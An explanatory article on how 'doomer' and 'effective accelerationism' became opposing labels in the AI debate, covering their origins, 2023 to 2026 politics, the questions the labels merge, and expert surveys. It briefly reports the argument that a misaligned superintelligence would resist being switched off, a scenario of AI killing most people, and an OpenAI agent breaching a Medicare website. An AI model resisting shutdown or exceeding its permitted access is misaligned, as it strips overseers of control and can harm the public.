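# "Doomer" and "accelerationist" as labels in the AI debate, and the positions between them

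## Where did "doomer" and "e/acc" come from, and how did they become opposing camps?

In the AI debate, a "doomer" is someone who thinks advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Opponents are usually the ones who use the word. An "accelerationist" favours faster AI development with few restrictions. Some accelerationists belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc (usually pronounced "ee-ack"), a movement named by its founders in 2022. Journalists began to treat doomers and accelerationists as opposing camps in 2023, but both words are older than that and were first used outside the AI debate.

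### Existential risk, superintelligence and p(doom)

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's people and about a tenth of everyone alive, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors rebuilt. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The worry is that people could lose control of such a system. They may fail to give it goals compatible with their own, and a system with other goals would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it could not reach those goals afterwards. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun reply that a machine has no built-in drive to preserve itself.

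A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A programmer named Tim Tyler seems to have coined the shorthand in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and it spread widely in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. The number is less exact than it looks because people attach it to different outcomes. Estimates vary widely even among people who take the danger seriously. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in AI safety, lists estimates ranging from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to more than 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger for longer than almost anyone, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 10 to 20%.

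### "Doomer" before AI

In March 2008 a Canadian newspaper reported on internet forums whose members expected society to collapse once oil ran short. Some of them called themselves doomers. They were often practical. One ran a website advising readers to eat lower on the food chain, refit their homes and think twice about having children. Another, a US Army Ranger, told his fellow doomers to keep a positive attitude.

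"Doomer" had meant someone who predicted disaster, but it began to mean someone who had given up in September 2018, when users of the message board 4chan started posting a cartoon "Doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had "simply stopped trying". He was one of several mocking "-oomer" figures modelled on "boomer". A year later Jonathan Franzen argued in *The New Yorker* that people should stop pretending they could avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on the essay introduced "doomer" to readers who had never seen 4chan. Climate scientists who wanted action then used the idea as a criticism. Michael Mann attacked a popular paper predicting the near-term breakdown of civilization for its "doomist framing", which he thought would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change.

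The word first appears in discussions of AI in that sense. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong arguing that humanity's chances were now so poor that people should aim to "die with dignity". One commenter, who did not object to working on the problem, complained that this attitude would push readers towards "ineffective doomerism". Another was disappointed to see Yudkowsky "doomposting". These critics largely agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger but disliked the resignation. The post on Astral Codex Ten, dated March 13, 2023, is an early prominent use of "doomer" for a position on AI risk. There too, the word comes from within the community worried about AI and describes a difference in degree.

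Opponents soon took over the label. That spring, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* attacked people who warned about AI and accused them of "fear-mongering" without evidence. The worried community had no good name to offer instead. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), its members gave up "AI safety" and then "AI alignment" because others had adopted each phrase for different work, and finally declined to follow Yudkowsky in calling their cause "AI notkilleveryoneism". That left "AI doomers", which Landau-Taylor says rhetorical opponents coined. Many of the people it refers to find it somewhat offensive, though some have adopted it, and a few organizations in Berkeley used it in conversation as plain shorthand for a set of beliefs.

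"Doomer" has no settled meaning either. The explanatory page *What is an "AI doomer"?* notes that the term is used pejoratively. It applies the term both to people who think extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it and to people who think extinction is highly probable. The term may therefore cover someone with a p(doom) of 5% as well as someone with a p(doom) of 95%.

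### The invention of e/acc

The other camp chose its own name. On May 31, 2022, a writer called "swarthy" published a newsletter post defining effective accelerationism, according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. Swarthy, who tweeted as @zestular, had developed the idea with three other pseudonymous users: @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord and @creatine_cycle. Beff Jezos, whose name is a pun on Jeff Bezos, announced the movement on Twitter as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that several users asked in reply what e/acc was, and that the political scientist Samo Burja lamented that accelerationism had become a buzzword.

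The name e/acc is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many effective altruists, especially those most concerned with the far future, had made existential risk from AI a priority and wanted AI companies to be careful. The founders of e/acc were reacting to them from the start. In a live audio conversation with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Beff recalled that the group "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and that "we bonded over that" (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). Mother Jones later called e/acc a repudiation of effective altruism, and at least one effective altruist complained that its founders had picked the name to mock people like him.

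Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, is the fullest early statement of the doctrine behind the joke. It derives the movement's politics from physics. To explain life, the physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and disperse more of that energy. This increases entropy, which is roughly the degree to which energy has spread out and become useless. Beff infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this better. In this account, replication is one way to do so, evolution follows from replication, and intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation.

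The argument then extends to civilization. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a kind of intelligence because it steers resources towards the ones that prove useful. A civilization that follows the "will of the universe" will therefore find and use ever more energy. Beff also describes the aim as climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they command the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. AI is the means, since greater intelligence finds more energy. Most of that energy lies beyond the solar system, so minds will have to move onto something hardier than biology. Beff accepts this and writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

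The safeguard in this scheme is competition. Beff borrows a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, in the form

rate of change of average fitness ∝ variance in fitness,

which means that a population improves faster the more its members differ. Regulation makes companies and technologies more alike, and so, by this reasoning, slows their adaptation. Regulators also work from simple models of a chaotic system and cannot hope to steer it. Many in the movement conclude that if artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, is dangerous at all, then many AGIs competing in a free market are safer than a few under central control.

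This chain of reasoning is weak at both ends. A reader's comment under Beff's post imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients will serve the ecosystem. The example is crude, but it illustrates the gap in the argument, since a natural tendency does not by itself create a duty. At the other end, Fisher's theorem describes how fast average fitness rises, not who will be among the fit. Beff acknowledges this, comparing AI to an evolutionary fork from the human line and expecting attachment to the human form to look, one day, as parochial as the belief that the sun goes round the earth. The quarrel with the doomers is therefore partly about whether it would be a loss if machines replaced humanity.

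Beff credits the idea of capitalism as intelligence to Nick Land, the British philosopher from whom most later accelerationism descends. Earlier groups on Twitter had already split Land's ideas into left, right and "unconditional" versions. Land's own accelerationism describes what is happening more than it recommends what to do. His *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* compares the situation to "a brake failure": events speed up, societies lose the ability to decide anything, and by the time people start to discuss acceleration it may be too late to act. E/acc's members are more hopeful and treat acceleration as something to choose, for the sake of abundance and the spread of conscious life. Land has expressed support for the movement, but some older accelerationists rejected it. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses it as "a centrist accelerationism",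 and reports that the investor Garry Tan had more or less confirmed this by describing himself as a moderate Democrat and e/acc as nonpartisan.

### 2023: two camps form

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no laboratory paused. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so a loose definition of "doomer" now included the people building the most advanced AI. The company heads could sign because the statement,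 unlike the March letter, did not call on anyone to stop.

Meanwhile e/acc gained money and fame. By July Andreessen and Tan had both added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Other labels multiplied too. Studio Dirt recorded "decels" (short for decelerationists) for anyone who wanted to slow down, and "safetycels" for those who put safety first. It also quoted a Twitter user who described the habit of using such labels as "pronouns for tech people".

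Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on October 16. Most of it praises growth, markets and cheap energy, but the section that mattered for the labels is "The Enemy". Andreessen (2023) writes that the enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also lists deceleration and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it is used. In the most quoted line, which 404 Media picked out, he says that deaths AI could have prevented if nobody had slowed it are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) described the essay as largely about "bashing Andreessen's ideological opponents".

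The manifesto closes with a list of "patron saints" that begins with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord and also includes Land. Yet Andreessen does not share e/acc's strangest belief, Beff's indifference to the human form. He insists that the machinery of technology and markets "works for us" and that people will always be its masters. The manifesto gave e/acc a famous ally, and it grouped people who feared extinction with environmentalists and content moderators as a single enemy. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, responded the next month with his own proposal, d/acc.

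By then, "doomer" was appearing in headlines. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, and a week later TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* treated the doomers as a single movement. It conceded that they might have reached their conclusions in good faith but argued that others were exploiting them.

On November 17, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost the entire staff threatened to leave, and within a week Altman was back and most of the board was gone. Because the board had explained so little, outsiders came up with their own explanation. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, from that December, sums up the account then current in the media, in which effective altruists who wanted to slow progress towards AGI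 had fought accelerationists who wanted "to push the pedal to the metal". Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* says the term "effective accelerationism" entered mainstream speech during the same crisis.

There was some basis for describing Altman's firing as a fight between doomers and accelerationists. Two of the directors who voted against him had ties to effective altruism, and Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief, had said publicly that AI development should slow down. But Altman didn't fit the accelerationist label well, since he had signed the extinction statement in May. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development, had caused the firing. A new board that included Altman's allies had commissioned the review, so it doesn't settle the question, but its conclusion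 matches what the old directors said on the day of the firing. Readers who first encountered both labels that November saw them used for the two sides of a boardroom fight, even though they fit the facts poorly.

In December *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The magazine had a forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver compare recordings of the two voices, and said naming him was in the public interest. That month the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned a defence conference against e/acc, which she called "effective acceleration", and Verdon gave a long podcast interview under his own name. The investor Joe Lonsdale later told listeners that Verdon had started e/acc to counter the "degrowth and doomer movements".

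### Into electoral politics

Donald Trump's victory in November 2024 gave accelerationists allies in government. Several technology executives, including Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation. Pincus used the phrase "effective accelerationism" when commenting on the result. Trump made the investor David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks kept using the "doomer" label in politics, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

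Campaign money followed in 2025. That August Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new super PAC, Leading the Future, with commitments of more than $100 million. Its founders wanted light, uniform national rules for AI. (Super PACs are US political committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates.) In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. By April Sacks had left the White House and launched his own super PAC.

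Both sets of donors behind these sums are helping to build the AI industry, and they are fighting over how to regulate it. Anthropic itself builds some of the most capable AI systems in existence. Its opponents nevertheless see the spending as a fight between doomers and accelerationists. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the company's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors.

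The labels do not follow party lines either. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk of extinction from AI "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister was calling for an international treaty on superintelligence.

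## Which disagreements do the labels merge, and how are they used in argument?

The labels cut across party lines partly because each one combines answers to several questions. Placing people on a single scale from "doomer" to "accelerationist" merges at least five: how capable AI will become and how soon, how likely a catastrophe is, how fast companies should build AI, who should control it, and which harms matter most. A person's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others.

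### Five questions on one line

Doomers and accelerationists both tend to expect AI that outdoes people at nearly everything, perhaps soon, and many of those who doubt it belong to neither camp. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will improve again, and that nobody has a good reason to put the ceiling just below human level. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do it. The models' improvement so far supports Alexander, but Pinker's point about experiments remains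 open, since a very clever system may still have to wait for a laboratory result.

Two people may both expect superintelligence within a few years but disagree about how likely catastrophe is, because they disagree about whether anyone can control it. Of the five questions, p(doom) covers only the likelihood of catastrophe. How fast to build is a separate question, because the answer depends on what a delay would do as well as on how large the danger is.

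People who agree about how fast AI should develop still disagree about who should control it, and none of the objections described here requires a belief in extinction. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development and proposed rules for the industry, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. On the American right, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, warns of "technofeudalism", which The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* explains as wealthy technology interests subjugating ordinary Americans. An interview by Qureshi (2026) with the journalist Jasmine Sun describes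 "AI populists", who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate power and who mostly protest against data centres.

Disagreement over which harms matter most has produced some of the worst hostility. Researchers in "AI ethics" mainly study harms such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, while those in "AI safety" are more concerned with losing control of powerful systems. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls that Scott Aaronson began working on safety in 2022 thinking the two terms meant much the same, and learned within months that the two communities "despise each other". When the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in March 2023, some of the sharpest criticism came from ethics researchers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, recount that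 these critics also wanted to restrain AI companies, but thought the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing.

### Two people with the same p(doom)

An invented example shows how far a forecast can be from a policy. Anna and Ben both put p(doom) at 10% if the leading companies carry on as they are. Anna thinks a delay would give safety research time to catch up and cut the risk to 5%. Ben thinks a less careful rival would fill the gap and raise it to 12%. The change each expects from a delay is

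Anna: 5% − 10% = −5 percentage points

Ben: 12% − 10% = +2 percentage points

Anna will support the delay unless its downsides, such as later cures for diseases, outweigh a five-point cut in the risk. Ben will oppose it even if it has none. An opponent could call both of them doomers because of their forecasts, though what Ben wants done makes him look like an accelerationist.

Their real disagreement may be narrower. Suppose Ben accepts that a delay which everyone observed would cut the risk to 5%, but thinks a rival who ignored it would push the risk to 15%. If *q* is the probability that such a rival steps in, the risk under a delay is

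15% × *q* + 5% × (1 − *q*).

This comes to Ben's 12% if *q* is 0.7, and to 10%, the same as carrying on, if *q* is 0.5. So Ben should switch sides if something, perhaps a treaty with inspections, convinced him that a rival would probably not step in, which nobody could learn by asking for his p(doom).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that declining to build AI either forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the choices of developers and governments change the risk. On that view, a p(doom) estimate is incomplete unless the person giving it says which choices they are assuming.

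The example also bears on a puzzle the Internet Governance Project (2026) raised in August. It describes one story in which the world must slow down together to keep control of AI, and another in which America must beat China. The two stories lead to conflicting policies, yet many of the most powerful people in AI governance seem to believe both. They may be confused, but someone can consistently want every country to slow down and, if that proves impossible, want their own to stay ahead.

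### People who do not fit

On September 15, 2026, the news agency AFP published a guide to the debate, which eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). The guide describes three groups: doomers, accelerationists and companies "proceeding with caution". AFP names Amodei as the best representative of the doomers inside the industry, although he runs one of the companies building the most capable AI and believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. AFP places OpenAI in the cautious group, although OpenAI, like Amodei, builds such systems and speaks of their dangers.

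AFP adds that critics call Amodei's stance hypocritical. The charge is strongest if "doomer" means someone who thinks nobody should build advanced AI. A person with Ben's beliefs could run a careful AI company without contradicting himself. Those beliefs are also convenient for the head of an AI company, which is a reason to examine the claim about rivals closely.

Alexander is also hard to label, because whether he seems a doomer depends on whom he is compared with. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at between one in five and one in three, and that he helped write "AI 2027", a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Most people would call that a doomer's forecast. But Alexander explained in a March 2023 post why he was less of a doomer than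 others, and he is a moderate compared with Yudkowsky.

Pinker's essay, from November 2026, aims to separate AI safety from AI doom. The distinction allows for people who want AI made safe but do not expect it to kill everyone. It fits Alexander less well, because his odds imply that humanity will probably survive. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary in the novelist's voice, observes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. They disagree about what kind of thing AI is and whether odds like Alexander's, which Pinker calls "moods with decimal points", mean anything.

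Other critics reject both camps. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who works on the harms of existing AI, coined the acronym TESCREAL with the philosopher Émile Torres. It stands for seven overlapping movements and philosophies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. They trace both doomers and accelerationists to this family of ideas, in which artificial general intelligence determines humanity's future. According to Bristow and colleagues, people on the safety side reply that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people calling for it believe.

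Political alliances can be just as hard to classify. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, written for journalists new to the subject, Justen mentions that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren were on the same side of an AI bill.

### Maps with more than two camps

The Munk Debate held in public in Toronto in June 2023 is easier to understand as having three sides rather than two. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them, for different reasons. LeCun expected AI to bring great benefits and regarded its dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence in the near term and was more worried about disinformation and lost jobs.

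If the debate has three sides, each pair agrees on something. Doomers think AI is advancing very quickly, and so do enthusiasts such as LeCun's allies in Silicon Valley. Enthusiasts and critics who focus on AI's present harms both think extinction gets too much attention. Doomers and these critics both think AI companies face too little regulation. These overlaps explain alliances that would look strange on a single spectrum, but three groups are still too few. Bengio worries about concentrated power as well as extinction, and company heads such as Amodei fear a catastrophe while building the technology that might cause it.

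Fortune (2023) similarly counted "at least three extremes", including warnings of doomsday, Marc Andreessen's call to build as fast as possible, and the firmly negative view of Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide NPR published in September 2026, describes the debate as "not a clash between two opposing sides". It opens with portraits of Gebru, Amodei, Bannon, David Sacks, Geoffrey Hinton and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who would be hard to sort into two sides.

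Bristow and colleagues prefer listing the disputed questions to naming more camps. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether anyone can measure "intelligence", whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether companies gain from talk of extinction. Bristow and colleagues write mainly about the split between ethics and safety, and they find much common ground between the two sides, including support for strong regulation and distrust of technology companies. In the published abstract, they apply the same lesson to the conflict between e/acc and more cautious views.

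*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, posted December 2025, revised September 2026) is the most systematic attempt to find out where people disagree. The study used several language models to analyze interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which is popular with AI researchers. The models broke each opinion into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and values. About three quarters of the 1,943 conclusions required premises that the speakers had left unsaid, which the models supplied. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

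The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and classified a pair as incompatible if one person could not hold both. They classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk as incompatible, compared with 37% on employment and 26% on human relationships. For each incompatible pair, the models searched for the premises behind the conflict. On existential risk, these were mostly forecasts and claims about cause and effect. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about relationships, for instance over whether comfort from an artificial companion counts as real connection.

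One comparison is between LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people cannot control superintelligence permanently. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects each person's AI assistant to block manipulative AI the way a filter blocks spam, and expects advances to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compares lasting control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a bug.

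If the finding holds generally, evidence could narrow much of the dispute about extinction. But guests on one podcast may not represent the wider debate, and speakers left 43% of their value premises unstated, so the result for values depends heavily on what the models inferred. Beff Jezos's indifference to whether machines replace humanity also reflects a disagreement about values, which better forecasts would not remove.

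### How the labels work in argument

Because "doomer" covers such a wide range of estimates, a speaker can attack the people with the highest estimates and leave listeners to dismiss everyone else given the label. Amodei complained about this on a podcast on July 30, 2025. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said, and he mimicked his critics: "This guy's a doomer. He wants to slow things down" (Fortune, 2025). His father had died in 2006 of a disease, and The Decoder reports that a treatment developed a few years later raised the recovery rate from 50% to 95%. Amodei offered this as proof that he understood the harm delay can do.

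Fourteen months later Amodei did call for slowing down. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to advance much faster, and he remained as hopeful about medicine as before. The critics he mimicked had described his later policy correctly, but the label gave no reason to think the policy was wrong.

People on the cautious side also portray moderates as extremists. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the warning but objected that its portrayal of people more worried than Amodei was in places "on the level of a clear strawman". AFP similarly lists LeCun in the "go-faster camp", though the only opinion of his it reports is that warnings of existential danger are overblown. That opinion is about how likely the danger is and doesn't establish how fast he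 thinks companies should build.

People in the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety also often dismiss an argument with a label instead of answering it. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers object to words such as "fearmongering" and "criti-hype" being used in place of a reply, and that some people have dismissed the concerns of ethics researchers as "pet issues". In his October 2026 letter to Pinker, Alexander at least separates personal criticism from his reply to the arguments. He calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and promises to impugn his honour, but only after answering his arguments in order.

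The most common tactic is to impute motives to opponents. In June 2023 Andreessen applied an old idea from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers", to AI. Under Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from it. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, while the bootleggers are company heads whose preferred regulation would, in the words Fortune quoted, "form a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors". This classifies every opponent as either sincere but naive or insincere and greedy, so nothing opponents say about their own motives can count against it. People can, however, check its claim that safety rules would burden small companies more than large ones.

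The same month, *The Atlantic* published an article titled "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", which accused large technology companies of using talk of an apocalypse to distract from harms their products already cause. Andreessen thought the companies wanted regulation, while critics who called doomerism a decoy suspected them of trying to escape it. By June 2026 the charge had been shortened to "doom marketing", and The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) named Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, among those making it.

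Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that the warnings bring no commercial advantage. Fortune (2026), discussing Amodei's January essay, called it as much "a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, and explained that Anthropic's safety work also makes its models more reliable, which business customers like. A warning can be sincere, profitable and true at once. Motives matter more to Karpf's question of who should write the rules than to whether the danger exists.

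Each side accuses the other of bad faith. In a September interview with CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. That month, critics of the safety movement were calling it a "psyop", a campaign of psychological manipulation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replied that industry insiders and political groups with their own interests were promoting that story. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also spread the warnings about AI, so each side can cite the other's funding as a reason for distrust.

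Calling the other side a cult goes further, because it implies that its members cannot be reasoned with. AFP reported in September 2026 that Andreessen, Sacks and their allies were fighting what they call a well-financed doomsday "cult". A week later, Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, blamed the AI companies' "fixation on a coming machine god" for worsening the ordinary security risk that an OpenAI agent had exposed by breaching a Medicare website. The label TESCREAL, which covers both camps, similarly encourages readers to judge a claim about AI by the philosophy of the people who make it. Three-way maps of the debate can also impute motives, as Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) does to every faction in its title.

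### The case for the labels

The labels are quick to use, and sometimes they fit. When Kaste (2025) told NPR's audience that "AI Doomers" wanted to hit the brakes, he used Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as his example, and few listeners could have misunderstood Soares's position. Some people also choose the labels for themselves, as the founders of e/acc did, and as Alexander did when he said how much of a doomer he was. A critic can also use the word and still engage with the substance. In the subtitle of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) grants that AI's dangers are real before suggesting that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

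Organised camps also exist. When Trump signed his AI plan in July 2025, Fortune (2025) described the day as a victory lap for the "accelerationists", whom Sacks then led in Washington. Both sides now pay for election campaigns, and that contest would be harder to understand if reporters refused to name the camps.

Problems start when people use a name for a few organisations and donors to describe what everyone else thinks. Bristow and colleagues borrow the term "ideological sorting" from political science to describe how people with mixed opinions end up in two exclusive groups. As sorting increases, stereotypes become easier to apply, and there are fewer "surprising validators", people trusted by one side who agree with the other on a particular point, as Bannon did with Warren.

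## Where do experts and the public stand?

Experts' survey answers mostly don't show a split into doomers and accelerationists. In such a split, answers would cluster at two extremes, and a person's answer to one question would predict their answers to the others. One small survey of experts did find beliefs that tend to go together. Most Americans agree that AI is moving too fast, but they disagree about what to do. Of the five questions that the labels merge, researchers and pollsters have mainly asked about how likely a catastrophe is and how fast AI should develop. They have also asked whether AI will do more good than harm.

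### Expert forecasts in 2026

The newest expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to the public and to "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. In all, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026.

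Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Respondents answered for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) puts the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. (Half of the experts gave a higher figure than the median and half a lower one.)

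These figures are not p(doom) estimates, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people. They also don't predict how fast AI will progress, so two experts could accept both figures and still sound far apart if one expects slow progress and the other rapid progress.

From June 16 to July 7, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the benefits of AI. The table combines the catastrophe forecast with two results from the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

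| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The panel's medians show greater danger and greater benefit in the same scenario, although doomers are supposed to stress the danger in the first row and accelerationists the benefits in the other two. The medians don't show whether the same people expect both. In their written comments, both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow as large as the one in the first row, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

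Experts think an AI disaster is more likely than the public does, but they are also more hopeful about AI's overall effect. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the public gave 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, but only 42.0% of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A likely explanation is that experts expect AI to matter more. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25.

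### What AI researchers said in 2023

An older and much larger survey gives a better idea of whether the same people expect both benefit and danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The results are now dated, though the journal version appeared only in October 2025. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the same month, mentions a 2024 edition with results "coming soon".

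Grace and colleagues told respondents to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Good outcomes seemed likelier than bad ones to 68% of them. But 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome. As a share of everyone who answered, that is

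0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33.

So about one researcher in three was an optimist overall but also a doomer under the loosest definition. Among pessimists, 59% also gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

Most of the researchers also took a middle position on speed. Asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, four in five chose the current speed (27%), "somewhat slower" (30%) or "somewhat faster" (23%). Another 5% chose "much slower" and 16% "much faster". The question assumed that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so respondents did not have to worry about careless rivals getting ahead.

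In one group of respondents, 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. In another, 70% wanted society to give more priority to research on making AI safe. If both groups were typical, at least a quarter of the researchers held both opinions, since the shares add up to 125%. Someone can think that the public alarm is ill-informed and still want more safety research, though the two opinions would look contradictory on a single scale.

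### Averages, wording and samples

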